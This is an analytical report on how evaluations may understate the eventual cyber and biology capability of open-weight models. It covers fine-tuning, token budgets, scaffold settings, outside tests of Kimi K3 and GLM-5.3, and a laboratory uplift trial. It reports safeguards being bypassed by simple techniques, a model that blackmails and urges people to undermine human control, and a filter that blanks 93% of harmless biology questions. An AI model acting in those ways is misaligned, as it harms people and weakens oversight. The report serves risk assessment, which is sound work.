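pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here n is the number of recorded attempts at a task, c is the number that succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the record all failed. If a model solves a task in 3 of 12 recorded attempts, its pass@1 is 25%. C(9, 2) is 36 and C(12, 2) is 66, so its pass@2 is 1 − 36/66, or about 45%.

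If every attempt has the same chance p of success, whatever happened in the others, the formula becomes simpler:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. If the target locks after three attempts, the chance falls to 14%. The same model can therefore look dangerous or fairly harmless depending on how many attempts the attacker gets.

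Real curves are flatter than this, mainly because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt on half the tasks in a test and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 5%, but 12 attempts now solve 36% of the tasks instead of 46%, and 50 attempts solve 50% instead of 92%, after which more attempts cannot raise the score. The same model also tends to repeat its mistakes across attempts. In one run that Wei and colleagues published, the agent began repeating the same output at the fifth step and continued until it reached the 60-step limit.

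Wallace and colleagues allowed for this when they estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need on professional CTF tasks. They fitted this curve to its scores:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

When α is below 1, each further attempt adds less than an independent one would. If α were 0.5, for instance, 100 attempts would be worth only ten independent ones. Based on the fitted curve, gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts to reach 75%. If the attempts were independent and each had a 5% chance of success, 28 would be enough.

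The estimate of 367 attempts is an extrapolation and could be too low or too high. The formula assumes that the model will eventually solve every task. If it can never solve some of them, the true number is higher, or the model cannot reach 75% at all. But an attacker who changes the instructions after each failure might need fewer attempts.

### Why gpt-oss gained so little

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing, but none of their extra methods in cybersecurity added more than four points. Wei and colleagues added 23 points for $36. Wallace and colleagues attributed their small gain to the heavy reinforcement learning that gpt-oss had already received. Differences in counting and task difficulty probably explain more of the gap between the two studies.

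OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at each CTF task both before and after its attack, so its starting score already included the benefit of retrying. Wei and colleagues started from a single attempt, so their measured gains include that benefit. When the original agent also gets ten attempts, writing new instructions solves only 0.3 more tasks out of 36 than repetition alone, a difference of less than one percentage point. Self-training produced no clear gain. The redesigned workflow raised the score by about 8 points on single attempts and might have raised it by less over 12. With retries included in the starting score, as in OpenAI's test, the two sets of results are fairly close.

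The tasks also differed. Repeated attempts help most on tasks that a model already solves some of the time. Ten attempts raise a 30% chance of success to 97%, but a 0.1% chance to only 1%. The agent in Wei and colleagues' study solved more than half of the high-school tasks on the first try, so it could probably have solved many of the rest with more attempts. OpenAI's final test used professional tasks, and Wei and colleagues' agent failed nearly every time on the professional tasks in Cybench.

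So the explanation based on reinforcement learning isn't needed to account for most of the difference, though it may still be correct. A proper test would require attacking a lightly trained and a heavily trained model in the same way and comparing their gains on one benchmark, which neither study did.

*CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a modern open-weight model can have a lot of capability that further training can bring out. The paper tested Qwen 3.5, a large general-purpose model, on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real flaws in 188 software projects. The agent gets the code and a description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. Qwen 3.5 solved 29.6% of the tasks. After training on the successful runs of another open-weight model, GLM 5.2, it solved 58.1% with the same scaffold and one-hour limit per task. That was more than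 GLM 5.2 itself, which solved 43.3%.

The training seems to have changed how the model approaches problems more than what it knows. The original model hardly ever explored a problem systematically or checked its evidence, but the trained one did each about once per run. Wallace and colleagues had described similar weaknesses in gpt-oss, which gave up on promising approaches too soon.

OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful runs but saw no improvement. The practice tasks may explain why its result differed from that of Yang and colleagues. OpenAI used competition exercises, while Yang and colleagues built tasks from real software flaws and kept those that were hard for existing models. If so, OpenAI's test understated the maximum capability gpt-oss could eventually reach, because other people could later collect the data that OpenAI's training lacked.

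There are reasons to be cautious about the near-doubling. Qwen 3.5 started well behind comparable models on this benchmark, so it had more room to improve. Its practice tasks had the same form as the test, so the gain is narrower than a general rise in hacking skill. It is also unclear from the comparison how much reinforcement learning Qwen 3.5 had already received. And Yang and colleagues used 256 processors, far more than an ordinary user could rent, though well within the means of a serious company. Still, the jump between Moonshot's two versions of Kimi K3 supports the same conclusion.

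### More computing power and better scaffolds

An attacker can also let the model work for longer without changing its weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this with Irregular, an AI security company, and reported the results in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026). Models could process up to 50 million tokens per attempt, where tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They could complete about 8% of AISI's tasks with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same amount.

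These runs cost around $10 each on average, so 367 attempts at one task would cost less than $4,000. That price is for models other than gpt-oss, but it suggests that money would not stop a well-resourced attacker who can retry in private.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the gain as the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to about four hours when AISI raised its budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. No model finished AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, with less than 30 million tokens. A small test budget prevents models from finishing the longest tasks first, and those are likely to include the most worrying ones. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports a similar steady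 rise with computing power for seven models on two simulated networks, with no sign of levelling off.

Outside cybersecurity, larger token budgets raise scores substantially on some benchmarks and barely on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven benchmarks. On cybersecurity (CTF) tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the usual budget to five million tokens added about 12 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, nearly doubling the largest usual budget added only 0.3 points. Scores on HealthBench, which tests medical advice, also rose by only 0.3 points, although the new budget was more than 600 times the usual one.

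Feedback probably explains part of this. When McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam, the score rose by 25 points if the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points if they were not. An attacker trying to break a program gets this feedback by running each attempt. Someone asking a model for biological advice usually doesn't get it, which fits OpenAI's finding that taking the most common of many answers did not improve its biology scores. A test that uses a modest amount of computing is therefore more likely to understate eventual maximum capability in cybersecurity than in biology.

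Even in cybersecurity, a bigger budget sometimes doesn't improve results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an account of a joint testing exercise, describes a model that hit its token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, yet doubling the limit made almost no difference. The effect of a bigger budget also depends on the type of work. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rose with spending, but more expensive runs did not reliably do better in a test of one defensive task, investigating security incidents. If that pattern holds more widely, cheaper computing will help attackers more than defenders, and the harm from a given model could grow even if nobody changes its weights.

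Gains from scaffolds are just as uneven. Long tasks can produce more text than a model can keep in view, and scaffolds handle this in different ways. When the scaffold in Yang and colleagues' study simply cut text off, their trained model solved 45.6% of CyberGym tasks. With the same weights, it solved 58.1% when the scaffold had it summarise its progress shortly before space ran out. Yet *CyberGym* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, compared four existing agents, two for general programming and two for security, and found similar success rates for all of them. Fixing a serious fault in a scaffold can evidently add a lot, while swapping one sound scaffold for another may add little. The published scores don't show whether OpenAI's basic scaffolds had a serious fault or were already sound.

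### Stronger teachers and restored knowledge

Capability training no longer requires a company of OpenAI's size. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) describes how an independent team of seven trained three open-weight models on 164,269 verified runs. The models improved by an average of 23.76% on CyberGym and 10.49% across several sets of CTF tasks, and the best one reached 63.24% on CyberGym. Seven skilled people are still far from ordinary users, but if such a team can get gains this large, MFT tests probably overstate what professional teams could do by less than OpenAI's advantages in data and equipment would suggest. The smaller gain on CTF tasks also supports the view that OpenAI's choice of benchmark kept its measured gain down.

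Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that training an open-weight model on a stronger model's outputs closed about 40% of the gap between the two on hazardous chemistry tasks. The gain increased with the stronger model's capability and the amount of training data. The study measured the quality of written answers, which is weak evidence of whether anyone could carry out the work.

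Training can also restore knowledge that a developer left out. Wallace and colleagues did not try this with gpt-oss, and the studies that tried it with other models give very different impressions of how hard it is. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained small models from scratch without the most medical fifth of the training text. Then they measured how much medical text they had to train each model on before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on all of the text. Their largest model, with about one billion weights, needed 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Its original training had used about 200,000 times as much text.

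Glarou and Jaggi then tried a stronger defence, regularly adjusting the model throughout its original training to make it worse at predicting medical text. An attacker now needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many. But that is only about 20 novels' worth of text, which is not much of an obstacle where suitable text is easy to find.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the more encouraging result that models trained on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens. The two studies probably disagree largely because they measured different things. A model may learn to predict the typical wording of a field long before it can answer hard questions about it. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model was more than a hundred times smaller than gpt-oss-120b, so neither the 100,000 tokens nor the factor of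 20 is a forecast for a leading model.

Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data is a more likely obstacle than computing, and that collecting it could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. That would deter an ordinary user but not a well-resourced group. Filtering also protects less against an attacker who already has the right documents. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer, so such an attacker may not need to retrain the model at all.

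### Later methods applied to old weights

The argument that later methods will get more out of the same weights can be written down exactly. Let w be the published weights, M(t) the set of methods that anyone knows at time t, and S(w, m) the score that method m gets out of those weights. The best score available at time t is then:

C(t) = the largest S(w, m) for any m in M(t)

People add methods to M(t) and rarely lose any, so C(t) can rise but not fall. A sound score on release day is therefore a lower bound on C(t) from then on.

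This establishes the direction of the error but not its size, which depends on how much capability later methods add. The experiments show several ways the error could be large. Someone may build better practice tasks, as Yang and colleagues did. An attacker can also repeat an old method with outputs from a newer, better teacher model and get more from the same weights. AISI points out that the price per token is falling, so more people can gradually afford large amounts of computing. Poorer attackers therefore gain capability even without new methods.

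But old weights limit what a new method can achieve. AISI found that newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, and that before late 2025 extra budget had rarely changed results much. On the 20-hour simulated attack, the oldest model that McFadyen and colleagues examined soon stopped making progress however many tokens it had. It would therefore be a mistake to add gains measured on 2026 models to a 2025 model's scores. The gains from different methods also overlap, because several of them fix failures on the same tasks. In Wei and colleagues' study, repetition and new instructions each eliminated more than half of the failures, but that doesn't mean using both would eliminate all of them.

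Testers do not yet have a good way to predict how far C(t) will rise. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists this among its open problems. The company considers the relation between an attacker's resources and the resulting risk "poorly understood", and asks whether cheap training runs could predict the results of expensive ones.

The argument is much weaker as a claim about marginal risk, because newer models usually arrive with the newer methods. Yang and colleagues raised Qwen 3.5's score by 28.5 points, but an attacker could have downloaded Kimi K2.7, which scored 51.7% on the same test without any special training. The modified Qwen scored only 6.4 points higher than Kimi. Few attackers would put months of effort into an old model when a better one is free. The exceptions are attackers whose hardware can run only smaller models, and periods when developers hold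 back the dangerous skill from new releases, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In those cases, an old model with new methods could be the most dangerous one an attacker can use.

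## Outside tests of released models, and how the comparison changes over time

The risk that old weights add depends partly on what newer models can do. Government institutes and security companies measure this by testing models they didn't build. They usually test a model roughly as released, without malicious fine-tuning, so their scores tend to understate the model's eventual maximum capability. The size of this error depends heavily on how the tester sets up the model.

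### Kimi K3

AISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Moonshot had launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The results came out on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One of the two tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model has to write an exploit, which is a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, and the last stage is running any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32.2% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.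 K3 did not reach the last stage for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models reached it for an average of 20.

In the other test, the 32-step simulated network attack, the leading US models reached step 28.5 on average, and K3 reached step 17. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that stops at step 17 has probably done less than half the work. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

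One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. However, the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, and a deliberate route to the target. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directs it and gives it initial access.

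The assessment mentions no fine-tuning, and the institutes published it before Moonshot released the weights. They limited each network attempt to 100 million tokens and state no limit for ExploitBench. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber capability therefore comes from ExploitBench alone, while their estimates for other models draw on more benchmarks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so removing refusals would probably have added little. The assessment does not show how much K3's capability could improve with training.

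Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning could add a lot. The Decoder suggests that K3's weak hacking scores may reflect a gap in its training data. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's models, which block advanced hacking requests and so would have taught K3 little about hacking. If this explanation is right, someone with suitable data could fill the gap. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro also did far better than K3 on Moonshot's in-house hacking test, even though the company had removed security data from K3.1 Pro's training.

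The security company Irregular ran K3 on its own machines, as an attacker could. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. K3 completed none of the tasks in a harder set, which involved open-ended research on real software. Irregular thinks open-weight models now trail the best closed models more in reliability over long tasks than in basic security knowledge. As with gpt-oss, general training or a better scaffold might fix that weakness.

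### When the setup decides the score

The clearest evidence on setup comes from Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is separate from the British one. In October 2026 it ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the test in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 first scored 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

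The institute had expected GLM-5.3 to score higher, so it examined the records. GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so it could not score on them, whatever it had written. The testers then changed three settings that controlled whether the scaffold turned on the model's reasoning mode and kept its earlier reasoning available. With the new settings, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37, reversing their order. Because the institute changed all three settings at once, it cannot tell how much each contributed.

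Other testers have also run the two models on ExploitBench. The table gives their scores as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model | Tester and setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Japan's institute, first settings | 17.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | Japan's institute, revised settings | 21.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI and CAISI | 24.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's institute, first settings | 3.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's institute, revised settings | 52.1% |
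| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | about 54% |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, best of three attempts | about 61% |

The scores span about 7 points for GLM-5.2 and more than 50 for GLM-5.3, so a setup that works for one model can fail badly with the next. The Japanese testers found the fault because the first score was implausible. They might have accepted a result of 15% or 20%, which would still have been far too low.

Correcting the settings added 48 points, more than most of the training experiments described earlier did, although the benchmarks differ. A developer with a similar fault in the MFT test of its own model would greatly understate that model's eventual maximum capability. If the fault affected only the rival models in the comparison, the developer would overstate the marginal risk of its release.

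The corrected score also has limits. 日本時事新聞 reports that the institute tested V8 by itself, without the other protections of a real browser. The flaws were already public, so the model may have seen solutions to them in training. The institute also warns that a failure under one set of conditions doesn't prove that the model lacks the capability.

The test setup can also change how willing a model seems to do harm. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two configurations of K3. In the first, Moonshot hosted the model with its filter active and reasoning on. In the second, a different company hosted the published weights with no filter and reasoning off. In a scenario where the model could blackmail someone, it did so in 4% of runs in the first configuration and 22% to 26% in the second. Attempts to persuade people to undermine human control rose from 7% to 95%.

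The host, filter and reasoning all changed together, so Agarwal's comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them. The blackmail and persuasion tests also measure what the model tends to do rather than what it can do. But Moonshot's filter returned an empty answer to 93.1% of the harmless items from a set of biology questions, while Agarwal puts the model's accuracy on that set at 88.9%. Someone who ran a capability test only on Moonshot's service could therefore have concluded that K3 knew almost no biology.

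### How far open-weight models trail

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that recent open-weight models match closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models from January to September 2025. The newer estimate is based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

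UK AISI writes that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" the maximum capability of open-weight models, because it did not try to improve their performance with special elicitation. When the institute repeated the short tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro still matched the same closed models, which suggests that the smaller token budget did not cause the underestimate. But the institute gives no measurement to support the word "slightly", and getting one would probably require the elicitation it left out. The Japanese test and the training experiments both suggest that the error can be large for some models.

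CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and got a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber capability on par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

The most recent estimate for cybersecurity comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. In October, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

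The gap has not necessarily widened since UK AISI's estimate, because UK AISI and Epoch measure it differently. UK AISI counts from the release of the closed model to the release of the open one, while Epoch counted back from October. By UK AISI's method, GLM-5.3 was roughly four to five months behind when it came out in August. Epoch's figure also predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November.

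The gap in general capability is somewhat smaller. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date.

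These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are if they rely on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, or on very similar material, which may explain part of the difference.

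Attackers also may not be able to use the full capability of a closed model that is several months ahead. The British and American institutes switched off the system-level safeguards on US models to measure their full capability, but the public versions have them on. SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. A weaker open model may be the most capable one available to an attacker who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards. Comparing it with the closed model's full capability would then understate what the open model's release adds.

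Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, make this argument in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's models. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer. However, the British and American institutes also met no effective resistance when they tested K3. Closed models also vary in how secure they are. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of general-purpose ways around the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

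### The argument from stronger successors

Sceptics can accept that C(t), the best score anyone can get from old weights at time t, will rise, and still doubt that this adds much risk, because stronger models will be available by then. Let B(t) be the best score the same attacker could get from every other model and tool available at that time. The capability that the old weights add is then:

A(t) = the larger of 0 and C(t) − B(t)

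Marginal risk, A(t), shrinks whenever the capability of other models, B(t), rises faster than that of the released model, C(t), and it is zero once another model is as good. A malicious fine-tuning (MFT) test could therefore greatly understate the released model's eventual maximum capability without understating marginal risk at all, if the capability it missed emerges only after other models have surpassed that level.

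Events in 2026 fit this argument well. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, and under the same revised settings in Japan they scored 21.0% and 52.1%. An attacker who stayed with GLM-5.2 would have had to raise its score by 31 points to match GLM-5.3, which was free to download. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that both models have the same base model, so the comparison also shows how much capability further training can add. However, outsiders may lack the company's data and computing power.

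But a stronger successor doesn't always arrive quickly. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, three months after OpenAI released gpt-oss. Kimi scored higher than gpt-oss on one set of security tasks (50.5% against 42.2%) but lower on Cybench (40.0% against 49.5%). DeepSeek's models also scored below gpt-oss on Cybench. For that type of task, gpt-oss may still have been the best open-weight model months after its release, in which case any improvement to it would have added to marginal risk.

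The months before a successor arrives can matter too. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos Preview model for this reason. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before comparable models became widely available. An open release that narrows the gap by two months gives defenders two months less to prepare, even if another developer would have released an equally capable open model soon afterwards.

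The argument also treats B(t) as independent of the earlier release. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 on successful runs by GLM-5.2 and nearly doubled its score on CyberGym. Releasing a model can therefore help people build the stronger models that later make it look harmless. A full account of GLM-5.2's marginal risk would include its contribution to those models, but A(t) leaves that contribution out.

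### Small steps and total risk

The main reply to the argument from successors is that developers can use it to excuse every release in a series. Each developer finds only a small difference from the best model already available, and nobody has to justify the total increase. Even people who use marginal comparisons accept much of this. Wallace and colleagues warned that continued progress could bring small open models to OpenAI's High threshold, and Bengio and colleagues warned that small increases in risk can compound.

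ExploitBench shows how quickly this can happen. In the joint British and American test, K3 scored only 8 points higher than GLM-5.2, and neither model achieved code execution on any task. GLM-5.3 followed within weeks, and in the Japanese test it achieved code execution on seven of the 41 tasks. The best open-weight models made this gain in about two months.

A model can also trail the closed frontier by months and still be dangerous. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on six recent releases of Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox's security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from those fixes and built attacks that could read files and steal passwords from anyone who loaded a malicious page. The computing cost about $1,000. Because the attacks targeted complete browsers,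 this result is closer to real harm than the Japanese test of V8 alone.

Irregular's tests point to the same rise in absolute capability. Irregular reports that, at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on the company's multi-stage scenarios. By October 2026, GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 such scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

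The cumulative argument is weaker when applied to a single developer, because total risk may hardly change if that developer withholds its model while others keep publishing. The argument therefore works better as a case for common limits, or for comparing every release with the models available on a fixed date, than as a criticism of one company's MFT test. With little extra work, a developer could report both what its model adds to the best model available today and what it adds to the best one available a year ago.

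Adding up the risks also leaves out the help that open-weight models give defenders. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing these models, used one of them, GLM-5.2, to defend itself when OpenAI's models tried to break in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that this is overstated, because attackers adapt faster than the organisations they target. In The Next Web's account of the argument, a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital cannot adapt that quickly.

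## Trials with people: from a model's score to a finished task

In a cyberattack, a model can do much of the work itself, so testing the model comes fairly close to testing the attack. In biology, a person has to turn the model's answers into laboratory work, so whether a higher score means more danger depends on what people can do with those answers. Since 2025, several groups have measured this in trials where some participants get a model and others have only the internet. Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with the next best help available.

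### The bottleneck argument

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about bottlenecks applies most clearly to biology. An attacker has to obtain materials, do delicate work by hand, spread the result, and keep all of it secret, perhaps for months. The attack fails if any of these steps fails, but written benchmarks mostly cover planning and troubleshooting.

The argument can be put as a product. If p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, and each later p is the chance of completing that step once the earlier ones have worked, the chance of completing all n steps is:

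P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In a hypothetical five-step attack, a certain kind of attacker completes the steps with chances of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, so the whole attack succeeds 0.6% of the time. If a model triples the chances at the second and third steps, to 0.9 and 0.6, and changes nothing else, the attack succeeds 5.4% of the time. The ninefold rise and the remaining failure rate of about 95% are both correct, so people who disagree about whether the model is dangerous can each cite an accurate figure.

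Neither figure is much use without the number of people who try. The table gives the chance that at least one of them succeeds, if their attempts are independent.

| People who try | Without the model | With the model | With the model, if one step is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 5.4% | 0% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 43% | 0% |
| 100 | 45% | 99.6% | 0% |

A 95% failure rate is reassuring if one person tries, but not if a hundred do, because about five of them would be expected to succeed. But if nobody can complete one of the steps, the chance of success is zero with or without the model, and a ninefold rise makes no difference.

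Few steps are impossible for everyone, though. Suppose the last step is impossible for 99 people in 100, and the remaining person has the chances given above. A hundred attempts then carry about the same risk as one attempt did before, and a thousand carry about the same risk as ten. The number of people who try still matters, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can complete the last step.

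Multiplying the average chances of completing each step can also make an attack look harder than it is, because people who are good at one step tend to be good at others. If half of a group has a 90% chance at each of two steps and the other half has a 10% chance, the average is 50% per step, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But 41% of the group would complete both steps. An attacker can also repeat a failed step while time and materials last, so a model that only saves time can still make success more likely.

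### Tacit knowledge

In biology, the bottleneck sceptics cite most often is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. For instance, an experienced biologist can see that a dish of cells looks unhealthy without being able to explain exactly how they can tell.

The best-known case for this view is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a study of attempts to develop biological weapons. It found that these programmes were slow and expensive and rarely achieved the results their sponsors expected, however much they spent. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so the work depends heavily on specialised knowledge, and Ouagrham-Gormley considers the lack of that knowledge the greatest barrier. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* applies the argument to AI. It argues that laboratory skill comes from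 working beside a mentor, and that training a model on text, even the entire internet, does not provide that experience.

The historical record is good evidence that money and published information were not enough. It doesn't show how much of the missing knowledge a patient adviser could have supplied, because the programmes had none. Before the current debate about AI, Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

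Scientists at SecureBio, the non-profit that had tested OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss, reply more directly in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026). They object that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. It covers expert judgment that somebody could write down but usually hasn't, muscle memory, and knowledge divided among the members of a team. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic hands-on techniques within days under supervision or within weeks alone, but needs years to learn to diagnose failures that no manual covers. They believe that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, and that biosecurity professionals therefore rely too much on attackers' inexperience.

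Jia and colleagues point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer biological systems. Plenty of people can therefore learn laboratory work, but most of these students had teachers, a working laboratory and colleagues to ask, which an attacker working in secret may not have. The claim that basic skills are enough to produce a dangerous result is also much more contentious than the claim that people can learn them, and it is hard to reconcile with the record of failed programmes.

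A model could plausibly supply the unwritten judgment, but it can't provide muscle memory through text. The argument therefore depends on which of the two holds beginners back, and a laboratory trial can test this.

### The largest laboratory trial

Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people for a much larger trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

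All participants took a four-hour course in using language models, then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers set them goals but gave them no instructions, and participants had to pick what they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant materials. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

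The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this as the trial's most demanding measure. Four of the 77 people with models managed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models either cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. So few people finished that two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead.

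A null result like this may reflect low statistical power (the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, at the completion rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

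Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would finish without models and 27% with them. They were badly wrong about how many people would finish, but they may have been right about the ratio, because the 2.25-fold increase they expected is inside the confidence interval.

The trial rules out a very large effect for these models when used by these people. A ninefold rise, as in the invented example, would have taken the completion rate from 6.6% to nearly 60%.

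The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit from using models. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, which is a significant difference, but it was one of many comparisons and could be due to chance. People with models also mastered this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 stages, they found that for 21 of them, a larger share of people with models than without reached the stage.

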